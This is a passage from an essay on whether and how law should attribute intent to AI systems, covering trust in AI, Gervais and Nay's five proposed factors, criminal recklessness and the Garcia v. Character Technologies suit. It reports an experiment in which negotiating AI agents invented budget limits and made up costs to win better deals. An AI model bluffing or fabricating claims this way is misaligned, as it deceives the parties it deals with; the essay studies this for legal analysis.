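The agent in the story only took a risk, so people had little reason to think it wanted to cause harm, whatever kind of agent it was. Knobe's participants similarly said that a chairman who didn't care about the environment had harmed it intentionally. These judgments are therefore better evidence of how people think about harm than of what robots want.

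People can also be too trusting. Myers and Everett describe research in which people's trust in 20 AI systems depended on how ethical and sincere the systems seemed, as well as how well they worked. They worry that people may take a machine's intelligence as a sign of good character. The same person could make both mistakes, trusting a clever machine too much until it does harm and then wrongly suspecting that it meant to do it.

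### Intent as a legal tool

Courts may not need to know what a machine wants. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been only a description of what is in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations.

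Gervais and Nay want courts to treat what an AI system does as intentional for some legal purposes, while holding people and companies responsible for it. They propose that courts consider five factors:

- how independently the system acts;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or sensitive the setting is.

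They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server program despite missing software, permission errors and other faults that the experimenters had introduced. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and claimed costs that their instructions didn't mention.

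Persistence of this kind is evidence that an agent has a goal, and the bluffing looks like a way to get a better deal. Neither suggests a desire to hurt the other side. The last two factors aren't evidence of intent, though they may be good reasons to hold somebody liable. This is less of a problem for Gervais and Nay than it would be for a philosopher, because they regard legal intent as a way of allocating responsibility.

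They are more cautious about criminal law and oppose attributing a guilty mind to the machine itself, because punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame and sanction. Prosecutors could instead ask whether the people who released the system knowingly took an unjustifiable risk, the kind of recklessness at issue in Cunningham's case. A company that deliberately avoided testing its system might count as having known what the tests would have found. Legislatures could also make it a crime to release a dangerous system without adequate controls, even if it has hurt no one.

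Civil courts have begun to consider harm involving AI systems without needing to decide whether the systems meant any harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot, took his own life. In 2025 the court allowed the case to go forward. It considered how the company had designed the chatbot and whether the company should have foreseen that users might become dependent on it.

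On this approach, malice in a machine would matter mainly as evidence against people. If a company's own tests showed that a system kept hurting users when the system had nothing to gain, and the company released it anyway, the company could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen the harm.
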